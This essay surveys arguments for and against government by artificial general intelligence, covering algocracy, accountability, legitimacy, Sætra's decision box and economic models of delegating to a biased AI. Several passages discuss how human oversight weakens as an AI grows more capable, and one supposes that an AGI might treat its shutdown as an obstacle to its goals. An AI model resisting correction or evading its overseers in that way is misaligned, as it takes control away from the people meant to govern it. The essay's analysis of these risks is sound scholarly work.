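# Government by artificial general intelligence: the arguments, and why proposals for algorithmic governance leave it out

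## What government by AGI would mean

Under government by artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with at least skilled human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks holds authority to make or execute public decisions. A statute may grant that authority, or the system may hold it only in practice, because the officials who formally decide have stopped doing so. In algorithmic governance, by contrast, algorithms carry out or support public functions while authority formally stays with people. Tax offices and benefit agencies have worked this way for decades. AI-assisted governance is narrower and covers only AI that advises, monitors or checks officials but has no power to decide. Some proposals support AI-assisted governance but rule out government by AGI.

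Another term in the literature is "algocracy", a concept the sociologist A. Aneesh developed in his 2006 book *Virtual Migration* for systems in which information technology constrains how far people can take part in public decisions. He compared it with bureaucracy, which orders conduct through law and office, and the market, which orders it through price; algocracy orders it through code. For example, an online form with no field for an unusual circumstance leaves people nowhere to record it, even if no rule forbids them to mention it. Algocracy is therefore broader than government by AGI, since people can lose their part in a decision without anyone having chosen to put a machine in charge.

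### How able the system would have to be

Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adopts the level "Expert AGI" from a scale by Morris and colleagues, which runs from no AI through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. An Expert AGI reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad variety of mental tasks. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a system in a benefits agency would have to match or beat about nine in ten trained caseworkers, and do about as well against lawyers, auditors and statisticians in their own fields. A superintelligence would far exceed any human or human institution across most cognitive tasks. A system could outdo each person in a ministry individually and still fall short of the ministry, which pools the knowledge of thousands of people.

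In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Elon Musk took this as the arrival of superintelligence, but in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that AI still cannot drive a car unaided in all conditions. In Tom's Guide's *Google's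 AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, which is within the current term of some parliaments.

Government by AGI requires a system with both ability and authority. Bullock and colleagues warn against conflating what a system can do with where people have deployed it. A crude system may have the power to cut off a family's income while a very able one does nothing in government except draft letters. Authority is easier to follow in a single case.

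### One welfare claim, four roles

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability payment. The law grants it to anyone whose savings fall below a fixed sum and whose condition "substantially limits" their capacity to work. The official has no choice about how to apply the savings test, but she has to judge whether the injury is limiting enough. Lawyers and political scientists call this room to choose among several lawful decisions discretion. Two conscientious caseworkers could read the same medical letter and lawfully reach opposite results. For this reason, Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, treats discretion as a key concept at the street level of the state, where public policies get their final form.

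**The system advises.** It summarises the medical file, notes that a letter is missing and estimates how similar claims ended. A caseworker reads this and decides. She holds the power, although a summary that omits the physiotherapist's report may sway her decision. Most government AI has so far done this kind of work. The US government began an inventory of its AI uses in 2023 and collected more than 1,000. Bullock and colleagues found that most of them produced data, simplified it or supported decisions, and found no agents carrying out varied and complex tasks on their own.

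**The system carries out fixed rules.** A program compares the worker's savings with the limit and refuses the claim if they exceed it, without an official looking at the case. The legislature chose the limit, and the people who wrote the software chose how to count a car or a joint bank account. The program appears to decide the claim, but it made neither choice. Power has moved from the caseworker to the people who design the rules and software. Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), named this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They observe that in some agencies the street-level official has vanished, and system analysts and software designers have become the key actors. They ask what happens to the designers' own discretion, and how a difficult case can still get a fair hearing.

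The US tax authority runs a program that automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Bullock and colleagues attribute part of these claimants' high audit rate, which falls heavily on Black single mothers, to this program. It targets their returns because fixed rules can handle simple returns but not the complicated returns of the rich. Poor people could therefore be audited more without anyone intending it. Bullock and colleagues expect a more general AI to do better, since it could consider context and handle complicated returns. That is a fair argument for more capable systems, but it is also an argument for letting them exercise judgement, which gives them discretion.

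**The system decides under human sign-off.** The system now interprets "substantially limits" itself. Bullock and colleagues sketch a possible process in which several specialised agents work in parallel, one on the regulations, another on case law and another contacting third parties for data, and a human administrator approves or rejects the merged result. In the worker's case, an official receives a reasoned refusal and signs it, which gives it legal force. Whether she has decided anything depends on whether she can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

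Invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose the system decides 2 of every 100 claims wrongly, and the official who reviews them catches half of these errors but also wrongly overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions. In 100 claims she corrects 1 error and introduces 4.9 (5 percent of 98), so the total rises from 2 to 5.9. An agency that counts errors will tell her to overrule the system less often, and she may well decide to do so herself. Time pressure also discourages overruling, since 400 files in an eight-hour day leave 72 seconds for each. The agency could send her only the doubtful claims, but then the system would choose which claims a person sees.

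When an official signs off on a system's decisions, power can pass from her to the system without any change in the law. The underlying cause is capability asymmetry, the gap in ability between the system that governs and the people who must check it. Her sign-off still has some value, because she can stop a run of refusals that has plainly gone wrong, and a court can ask her why she signed. How much value it has depends on her workload, her access to the evidence, and the consequences she would face for refusing to sign.

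**The system holds authority itself.** A statute makes the system's determination the final decision, and nobody signs it. The system settles what "substantially limits" means and what evidence suffices, and over many thousands of claims its reading becomes what the law means in practice. The program that checks savings also acts without a signature, but it has no such questions to settle. Earlier research on government AI advised agencies to limit full autonomy to clear, repeatable and fairly simple decisions. Bullock and colleagues think that AGI would remove the technical reason for that limit and make possible an "artificial bureaucrat", an AI agent that exercises judgement across increasingly complex tasks.

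If the worker can still appeal to a human court, the system holds roughly the power of a junior official. A system with more authority could award public contracts, the area for which Albania's prime minister appointed a chatbot as minister in September 2025. A system could also hold all executive power, which includes carrying out law, directing the administration and commanding its force.

Earlier plans for computerised government automated the handling of information or rules and left authority with people. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposed a computer network for processing information and controlling the economy, part of the line of planning known as OGAS. In Washington, Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned that such work might lead to "self-teaching computers" managing whole complexes of Soviet industry by 1970. Chile's government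 under Salvador Allende ran Project Cybersyn, designed by Stafford Beer, from 1971 to 1973. It was a decision-support system for the people who managed the national economy, and in 1972 they used parts of it to get through a strike by forty thousand truck drivers. Tim O'Reilly, the founder of a technology publishing company, popularised "algorithmic regulation" in 2013. He wanted laws to state goals, rights and limits in broad terms, and regulators to revise the detailed rules as programmers revise code. Rules could then change much faster, but lawmakers would still choose their purpose.

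### Delegation, accountability and legitimacy

Elected people do not make most public decisions themselves, so it would be too quick to object to government by AGI on the ground that they ought to. Modern government relies on delegation, in which a principal gives an agent the power to decide and the agent answers to the principal. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes the chain in parliamentary democracies: voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs back up the chain. An AGI that decides disability claims would be at the bottom, while one with a minister's powers would be in the middle, with human officials answering to it.

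The chain depends on accountability at each link, which Bovens defines strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The relationship has three parts. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, which often means explaining and justifying it. The forum can question the actor. The forum can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency helps with the first part but does not amount to accountability, because an agency can post its source code on a website without any particular body having to examine it.

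The system that refused the warehouse worker could supply a great deal of information. Bullock and colleagues point to two lines of research that might make that information trustworthy: monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network that drive its outputs. They call interpretability nascent and note that researchers do not agree on how to turn a model's internal workings into reliable explanations. A tribunal might therefore get a fluent justification for the refusal and be unable to establish that it was the real reason. Similarly, an AGI could answer a committee's questions at any length, but the committee would still have to judge whether the answers were adequate.

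Nobody can fine a program or end its career, which makes consequences look like the hardest part, but Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. On that reading, a court that annuls the refusal has imposed a consequence, and an agency that withdraws the system arguably has too. This weakens the common objection that a machine cannot be accountable because it cannot suffer. But Bovens also observes that many actors foresee a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies in advance. A human official who fears for her post will do this without being designed to. Whether an AI system did so would depend on how its developers had built and trained it, and a forum might have little means of finding out.

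A forum might then prefer to hold people responsible, but it would face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Bovens lists four options for the forum, which can hold to account the organisation as a body, its head on behalf of everyone below, any member for the whole, or each official for their own share. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate, but it fits an AGI worst, because no official has a share in the particular refusal. That leaves the agency and the minister. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions by people they have never met, and they can ask a second competent official to look at the file when something goes wrong. If an AGI were far more capable than any official, there might be no one competent to do that, and the minister would be less able to find out what went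 wrong.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. Bullock and colleagues reason from ability when they write that AGI may have an absolute advantage over human officials in scale, cost and quality, so that good governance would "essentially demand" widespread automation. They also list transparency, accountability and responsiveness as open concerns. But a lawyer in the public gallery may see the right verdict before the judge does and still have no power to pronounce it. The warehouse worker can ask whether the refusal was correct and also what gave this system the right to refuse him. Better accuracy helps only with the first question, unless superior competence can itself confer a right to rule.

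## The philosophical case for rule by AI, and the case against

Defences of rule by AI usually begin with the shortcomings of the people it would replace. In one of the boldest, *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that government has become too complex for any person or team of people to run well.

### The limits of human capacity

Atreides argues that laws, agencies and the economies they regulate keep growing more complex, while people's "cognitive bandwidth", the amount of information they can work through, stays much the same. When a problem exceeds this bandwidth, officials simplify it and rely on cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that save time but produce systematic errors. In 2022 the US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages. Individual bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages, although many readers start to simplify a research paper at about ten pages.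 Since 1922 the states of the American South-West have allocated themselves 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, which carries significantly less on average.

In his account, the usual remedies make matters worse. Specialists divide up the work, but this leaves gaps between their fields, and much gets lost when they explain themselves to one another. New rules against bias add to a system that was already too complicated. Outside consultants have the same mental limits as the officials who hire them, and may care mainly about the fee.

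Atreides thinks narrow AI tools fail for a similar reason. Each tool optimises the measure its makers gave it. If an agency buys software to make its hiring fairer, bias may disappear from the figures the agency tracks and return somewhere nobody measures, and the staff have another system they do not understand. His main example is the software that selects social media posts to maximise advertising revenue. He blames it for polarising the public whose opinions politicians then follow. He wants a system that could enlarge its own capacity to fit the problem, take in a whole tax code at once, find the loopholes and rewrite the code more simply.

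Some of his examples are weak. A customs officer who clears shoes doesn't need the chapter on steel, so a long tariff schedule may only show that officials divide their work. It also doesn't take a superior mind to see that a river cannot supply more water than it carries. The states that would have lost water had little reason to act on that knowledge, and a cleverer adviser would not have changed their interests. He has a better case where harm comes from the combined effect of rules that different offices administer. A worker who accepts a pay rise may lose more in three separate benefits than she gains in wages, even though all three agencies applied their rules correctly. A more general system might catch this problem, which a narrow tool inside one agency would miss.

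He also quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the data needed to plan an economy never reach a single mind. Atreides treats this as a limit on human minds that a larger one could overcome. But Hayek meant what people know about their own affairs, much of which nobody has written down, and a larger mind would still have to obtain that knowledge.

Atreides defines AGI as a system that has consciousness, emotional experience and free will to the extent that people have them. He counts any other system as a tool, even one that outperformed every official in the treasury. But he gives little reason to think that consciousness helps with work such as finding tax loopholes, and his argument works better as a case for general ability. He also has a stake in the argument, because his own laboratory is preparing such systems.

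He mostly wants AGI to advise governments "without directly making any governing decisions". But he adds that it should not follow popular opinion, which he thinks commercial algorithms have corrupted, and that its makers should align it with "mentally healthy" people. He does not say who would decide which citizens count as healthy. Whoever did would have a great deal of power over a system that officially only gives advice.

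### Sætra's decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) proposes giving AI authority. He asks whether a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it significantly outperforms human experts, and people have found no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons, even in retrospect.

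His argument for an AI that works like the box has three premises:

1. A society should evaluate policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to establish what those values are.
2. It should implement the policies that come out best.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting these policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

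He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. He calls this a technocracy, meaning that technical experts decide how to reach a society's goals while politicians or the people choose the goals. The defence is "shallow" because it is incomplete until he has dealt with the objections.

Sætra does not claim that AI has the ability described in the third premise. If it never does, he writes, readers can consider the paper "null and void". He offers two small precedents. The AI Economist, a research program, learned to set taxes in a simulated economy and improved productivity while reducing inequality. In WeBuildAI, people helped design the algorithm for a food donation transport service, which became more efficient and, in the participants' view, fairer. He concedes that such examples are limited. He also leaves out privacy, bias and the loss of freedom,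 so even if his argument succeeded completely, it would show only that AI technocracy avoids what he calls political harms.

Sætra's premises do not establish that the box should govern. Even if a society should implement the best policies and the box is best at finding them, a parliament could still consult the box, debate its answer and pass it into law. Sætra needs a further premise, that whoever finds the best policy should also have the power to impose it. He could defend this premise on practical grounds, since a parliament might spoil good proposals by amending them, much as a reviewer in a benefits agency can overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. That defence would show that the box governs better without a parliament, but not that it has a right to govern.

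### Being right and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone entitles them to rule. A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but that does not entitle her to go to his house and confiscate his cigarettes.

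Estlund's target is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), reconstructs the reasoning behind it:

1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of the procedure that led to them, and people should judge the legitimacy of procedures by these outcomes.
2. Every society contains a group who can recognise the better outcomes more reliably than everyone else.
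3. If there is such a group, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when its members have all or most of the authority.
4. Authority should therefore lie with the knowledgeable.

Estlund objects to the third step. In his view, a government may coerce people only if it can justify its power on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, a requirement called public reason. Reasonable citizens will disagree about who the experts are. Any group selected for its education will also overrepresent some classes and races, and its members may share biases that nobody has yet identified. Sætra groups complaints about elite bias under "technocrats are people, too" and observes that these complaints apply less easily to computers.

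Jason Brennan, the best-known recent defender of epistocracy, tries to avoid the fallacy. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares voters with a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or failed to understand it, the defendant could fairly object to their verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens can object in the same way when an ignorant electorate imposes a government on them. He argues that people have a right that those with power over them use it competently and in good faith. He therefore needs to show only that the incompetent do not deserve authority, not that experts do. His possible remedies include extra votes for the well informed and a council of qualified citizens that could veto laws. Another, "government by simulated oracle", uses surveys to estimate what the public would want if it knew more.

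Brennan's argument gives citizens a complaint against incompetent government, so it would support replacing such a government with a competent AI. It would not support replacing a reasonably competent parliament just because an AI could govern better. For that, Brennan would have to rely on his other view, that democracy is valuable for its results, as a hammer is, and that people should replace it when they find a better tool. Estlund's followers reject this view. The simulated oracle falls between the two positions, since it starts from what citizens want and corrects only for what they do not know.

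The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the classic critique of "guardianship", Plato's idea that a qualified minority should rule. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he argues that guardians would need moral understanding, the will to pursue the common good and technical knowledge, and that no group has enough of all three. He says there are no experts on moral questions whose answers others must accept. Technical knowledge is specialised, so an expert on reactors may know little about pensions. Even people who begin with good intentions are tempted to misuse power. Dahl accepts leaving particular decisions to experts, as patients do with surgeons, but citizens who delegate this way keep the final control that they would give up under guardianship.

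An AGI guardian could answer Dahl's complaint about specialisation, because by definition it performs at expert level across nearly all fields. It would belong to no social class, which weakens Estlund's worry about an educated elite, though the people who built it may belong to that elite. It might have no career to advance or family to enrich. A long record of success could persuade many reasonable people that it was an expert, but people could test its expertise only where they agree on what counts as success. They could check whether it predicted unemployment correctly, but not whether it was right about how much unemployment to accept to bring down inflation.

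Estlund's central point still holds, because he granted the expert's knowledge from the start, and more expertise does not supply the missing reason to obey. A defender of rule by AI could turn to Joseph Raz for a link between competence and authority. Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, a much abler AI would have a much stronger claim to authority. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. He also thinks the extent of authority varies with the subject and the person, so a pharmacologist has less reason than her neighbour to defer about drugs. An AI might therefore have authority over dosages and flood warnings but none over marriage, which is far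 from a general right to govern.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, separates three standards that these arguments tend to treat as one. Writing about online platforms and other systems that now connect people, he holds that those who govern through algorithms must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. Sætra assumes that his box does well on the first standard, and most of the objections he considers concern the other two.

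### Participation, legitimacy and morality

The first objection draws on Aristotle, who thought that people are political animals and realise their nature by governing themselves together. If so, people would be worse off without politics, even under good policies. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that a hedonist would happily exchange political activity for wealth and leisure. He adds that few people are politically active now and that bureaucrats already make most decisions.

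The last of these replies is the best, and it does not depend on how able the AI is. Large states gave up full participation long ago, but a citizen who ignores politics for twenty years can still join a campaign when the government plans a motorway through her village, and she may value that chance even if she never uses it. Under an AI technocracy, she could argue about the values that should guide transport policy but would have no say over the motorway.

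The second objection is that people will not consider a government legitimate if they do not participate in it. Sætra answers that an AI technocracy might make citizens more equal, since all of them would be free to debate society's direction and none could take part in forming policy. He adds that debates about basic values would be easier to follow than debates about tax law. He also points out that not all theories tie legitimacy to participation. For Thomas Hobbes, a government is legitimate because people contract to create it for their security, and on the instrumental view, democracy matters only if it produces better results.

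Sætra words this objection as a prediction about opinion, but people could accept a government that had no right to rule them, or reject one that did. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that theorists writing on automated decisions often make this error, equating legitimacy with public acceptance or with other values such as fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Sætra's instrumental reply equates legitimacy with these other values, and works only for readers who already think that results confer legitimacy. His point about equality is weaker still, because the subjects of an absolute monarch may be equal to one another but are not equal to the monarch. Critics who value non-domination (freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere) would object to that inequality even under a kind ruler.

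His remaining claim, that people would participate in setting the goals, depends on whether they can settle goals first and leave the means to the AI. A hypothetical town of 10,000 people might have to choose between two flood protection plans. Under the first, 100 people will certainly die over the next century. Under the second, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that 8,000 do, an average of 80 deaths. The second plan saves lives on average, but the town might reasonably reject it to avoid any chance of losing most of its residents. An AI can calculate the figures, but the choice depends on how much risk the residents will accept, and Dahl thought that political decisions are full of judgements like this.

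Sætra could treat tolerance for risk as one of the goals that people set, as he briefly does when he imagines an AI directing the response to a pandemic. But residents would have to state their tolerance in advance, for situations they have never considered, and many people discover what they think about a trade-off only when they see a plan that affects their own street. The AI could send its plans back to residents for approval, but the more often it did, the closer it would come to being an adviser.

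Sætra seems to have become less comfortable with the language of participatory algorithms. In a later lecture, announced by the University of Oslo, he argues that if democracy and human involvement are important, they may need new and stronger defences. He also warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI and the "democratization" of AI. In his 2020 paper, he relied on WeBuildAI to show that technocracy could increase participation. WeBuildAI's participants helped design a delivery service's algorithm, which gave them influence but not the power to dismiss whoever runs the service.

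The third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because they are incapable of morality. Sætra replies that this would also rule out self-driving cars, automated loan decisions and even brake assistance. Sætra adds that nobody tests the morality of politicians either, and that a machine incapable of morality cannot be immoral or corrupt. It might be enough for the machine to follow an external code of ethics.

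The examples defeat the objection as Sætra states it, however able the AI is. But a critic can easily narrow the objection by allowing brake assistance to stop a car while still wanting a moral agent to answer for a government decision to take away someone's home. An incorruptible ruler is also not necessarily safe, since a system that applied a badly chosen goal with perfect consistency could do more harm than an official who took bribes. Sætra concludes that accountability is the important issue here.

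### The threat of algocracy

Opacity is a harder problem, and Danaher bases his case against algocracy on it. He uses the term in Aneesh's broad sense, so an official may still be involved, and he explicitly excludes computers that seize power and rule in their own interest.

He distinguishes two worries about such systems. One is hiddenness, when governments or companies collect people's data covertly and without consent. This privacy concern had already produced a large literature and a good deal of law. The other is opacity, when humans cannot understand a system's reasoning. Full disclosure of the data would not help, because a tax office could tell a citizen every fact it holds about him and still be unable to say why its model selected him for an audit.

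His argument adapts Estlund's. One can favour algorithms over people for the same reason that one favours experts over the public, because they seem more likely to reach the right outcome, and the result may be a procedure that the people subject to it cannot follow. In short:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems reduces the scope for both.
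3. Growing reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Workers once shelved books with books, in an order anyone could learn. Under "chaotic storage", an algorithm assigns each item to any free space. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement and that it saves money, but they can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears the same could happen gradually in government, as officials adopt one useful system after another.

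The first premise raises the question of how much people need to comprehend. Danaher thinks it is not enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, although they need not understand every detail. Many tax offices run entirely by people would fail this standard. Danaher admits that citizens already defer to experts, but replies that this is a compromise they should overcome if they can. Read strictly, then, his premise implies that much of existing government is illegitimate, along with government by AI. It is more plausible as the claim that a procedure loses some legitimacy as people understand less of it. This reading also fits his view that legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes.

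Because outcomes matter to Danaher, he does not simply recommend resisting algorithmic governance. The technology is already so widespread that people hardly notice it, and dismantling it would be a moral loss. Understaffed tax agencies miss patterns in financial data that an algorithm would find, and the uncollected tax could pay for public services. Algorithms may also treat people more fairly than officials with unconscious prejudices do. Danaher knows that programmers can build the same prejudices into software, but he thinks careful designers could reduce them.

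He is no more confident about accommodating algocracy, and works through four proposals:

- **Human review.** The law could require a person to check automated decisions. The reviewer may be unable to follow the system, however, and if the law permits only systems that experts can follow, everyone else will depend on those experts. The threat of algocracy then becomes the threat of epistocracy.
- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning. But a modest improvement could do no more than bring ordinary citizens up to the level of the ablest people, who cannot follow the most complex systems either.
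- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could record officials as officials record them. This gives them more data without the means to understand it.
- **Partnership with algorithms.** Each citizen could have a personal AI assistant, or even merge with one. Most people would need others to build the assistant. Danaher also notes that in the best teams of humans and chess computers the human tends to defer to the machine.

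He considers some combination of review and enhancement the most viable answer, and doubts that enhancement will arrive in time.

Danaher was writing about data-mining programs that could not explain themselves, whereas an AGI could explain a tax decision to every citizen who asked. But Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that disclosing how systems work and giving "counterfactual" explanations both create problematic relationships of dependence among experts, officials and the public, although they promise to empower individuals. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have led to a different result. A disability claimant might learn, for example, that he would have received the payment if his savings had been slightly lower. He would then know what to change, but he would still have to trust whoever produced the explanation, and he would have learned nothing about whether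 the savings limit is fair. If an AGI explained its own decisions, he would depend on the system he was trying to challenge.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, criticizes Danaher on different grounds. He argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

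Danaher has an answer when people are still responsible for the system. The program that refuses a disability claim may owe the claimant nothing, but the agency that installed it owes him reasons and fails in that duty if it cannot give them. This answer gets weaker as authority moves to the AI itself, because if nobody in the agency has the power to decide, it is less clear who has failed in a duty to the claimant. That uncertainty is at least as good a reason not to give the AI this authority as it is to excuse the AI.

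### Results in place of reasons

Sætra had read Danaher and treats transparency as his fourth objection. He replies that people use experts, or AI, because these can do what others cannot, so getting better decisions means accepting some loss of understanding. Politicians already do not follow all of their economists' reasoning, but they can judge a tax reform by its effects. He claims only that AI technocracy could be better than what exists, not that it is ideal. He even argues that AI is transparent, because a decision is transparent "by definition" if nothing is secret, however hard it is to understand.

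The appeal to definition fails because it addresses secrecy, while Danaher's complaint is that people could have all the information and still not understand the decision. The comparison with economists is better, but a minister can ask a second economist and, if the two disagree, learn that the question is uncertain. If an AI were far beyond all human experts, she might have only another AI to ask, which might have the same flaws.

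Judging by results depends heavily on the ability that Sætra assumes. With the magical box, tests have already shown that the policies work. A real government would have to find out whether its policies work while carrying them out. The effects of a pension reform take decades to appear, and nobody observes what would have happened without it. In individual cases, the results may never reveal a mistake. If an agency wrongly refuses a disability payment, the claimant becomes poorer, but the agency's figures may not show that the refusal was wrong. Results are a reasonable test for traffic lights, where feedback is quick and people agree on what they want. Sætra concedes that the fear of errors nobody could uncover or correct is different from the ordinary risk of being governed by fallible people.

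### Who controls the box

Sætra's fifth objection is that accountability becomes unclear when AI makes decisions. He accepts that politicians could not answer for an AI technocrat as they now answer for their bureaucracies, because they would not control it as they control officials. He suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or creating a human council to supervise the machines.

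Producers could pay compensation, but they cannot easily answer for a policy they did not choose and could not foresee. Making them answerable for policy would also give them a reason to influence it, and Sætra notes that putting AI in power also, in a sense, puts its makers in power. Most of them are companies that seek profit. He argues that if nobody had made the box, no particular group would have reason to object to its rule. Real systems have makers, so this argument does not apply to any AI that a government could use.

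Sætra's proposal therefore depends mostly on the council, which is one of several conditions he sets for an acceptable AI technocracy. People must keep democratic control over society's fundamental values and its idea of the good society. They could do this by keeping representative democracy with a narrower scope, or through new forms of direct participation. Control mechanisms must monitor the AI for bias, discrimination and unintended effects, and backup mechanisms must be in place in case it fails or people decide to use it less. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when many machine learning models trained on normal behaviour had problems and people needed to be able to intervene.

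A backup government that might have to take over from the AI at short notice needs officials who can still run a tax system, and they will lose the skill unless they practise. It also needs an AI that accepts correction or shutdown, a property researchers call corrigibility. Sætra can take corrigibility for granted because the magical box only returns answers. An AGI that directed agencies in pursuit of long-term goals might treat a shutdown as an obstacle to those goals.

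The council has a more basic problem. The more capable the AI is than people, the stronger Sætra's third premise becomes, but the harder it is for the council to supervise the AI. If the AI is only slightly better than people, the council can check its work, but then a government loses little by keeping it as an adviser. Sætra's defence needs an AI good enough to justify giving up human authority over policy, yet simple enough for people to control.

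That is possible where an answer is easier to check than to find. A council of ordinary ability could confirm that a tax loophole exists once the AI had pointed it out. But then parliament could close the loophole itself, and would gain little by letting the AI do it. Transferring authority is more useful when decisions must be made faster than people can make them, as in the first days of an epidemic. In such cases the council would have to set the AI's limits in advance and judge its conduct afterwards.

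## A superintelligence with a limited mandate: six tests

A government might try to control a superintelligence by limiting its powers. A constitution would define those powers, and people would keep all others and could revoke the superintelligence's powers if it misused them. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) judges this arrangement by the standards that democracies apply to unelected bodies such as central banks and regulators. He finds that it fails at least four of six tests. He thinks the standards rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", which means that rulers and ruled have minds similar enough to follow one another's reasoning. The paper is a preprint. Rost directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, so he has a professional interest in finding that the problem needs new theory.

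His case has five conditions:

1. An AI system has a defined role in a government with several levels, and its abilities substantially exceed those of any person or institution across a broad range of matters relevant to governing.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties.
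3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not expressly delegated.
4. Human institutions have constitutional means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. They must reauthorise the arrangement at regular intervals.

He excludes world government, unrestricted authority and any replacement of democratic self-government. He also assumes that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, since no institutional design would help much if it did not. The failures he finds would therefore occur even with a system that tries to comply.

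Suppose several countries have overfished the sea they share because none of them will cut its catch first. They let a superintelligence set a binding catch limit each year, and each country keeps control of its own taxes, police and harbour rules.

### When delegation pays

Economists' standard model for deciding whether to delegate goes back to Bengt Holmström. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in its usual form. In the fishing case, let θ be the right catch limit, on a scale from 0 (no fishing) to 1 (the most the fleets could land). The ministers do not know θ and think every value equally likely, while the system observes it. If the limit is set at a, the ministers' loss is (a − θ)², known as quadratic loss, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The system's own loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias, the amount by which the limit it prefers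 exceeds the one the ministers would want.

If the ministers decide for themselves, they should choose the average, 0.5. Their expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) has the same result for a general distribution: a principal who decides without the agent's information picks the mean and has an expected loss equal to the variance. If the ministers delegate, the system sets the limit at θ + b and they lose b². Delegation is therefore better for them when b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29.

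Real ministers have scientific advisers and real systems make mistakes, but this changes the sum only a little. Each side then loses whatever variance its own information leaves, and the ministers' gain from delegating is

(variance left to the ministers) − (variance left to the system) − b².

If the advisers leave a variance of 0.05 and a fairly good system leaves 0.03, the ministers gain from delegating only when the system's bias, b, is below 0.14. If a superintelligence leaves no variance, they gain when b is below 0.22. Greater ability raises both the gain from delegating and the amount of bias the ministers should accept.

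A limited mandate makes delegation better still. In the same setting, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that the best ceiling on the actions of an agent with a known bias b, of up to one half, is 1 − b. If the bias is 0.3, giving the system full discretion leaves the ministers with a loss of 0.09, which is worse than deciding for themselves. If they forbid it to set a limit above 0.7, the loss falls to 0.054. With the best ceiling, the ministers do better by delegating than by deciding for themselves whenever the bias is below 0.5.

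All this assumes that the ministers know the system's bias, b. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption of the classic models unrealistic for AI. When the bias is unknown and the system has full discretion, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. A known bias of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.0625, so delegation is worthwhile. A bias that is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45 has the same average but gives an expected loss of 0.1025, which is too high for delegation to be worthwhile. A ceiling of about 0.68 would reduce the loss to about 0.05 and make delegation worthwhile again, provided that the ceiling holds.

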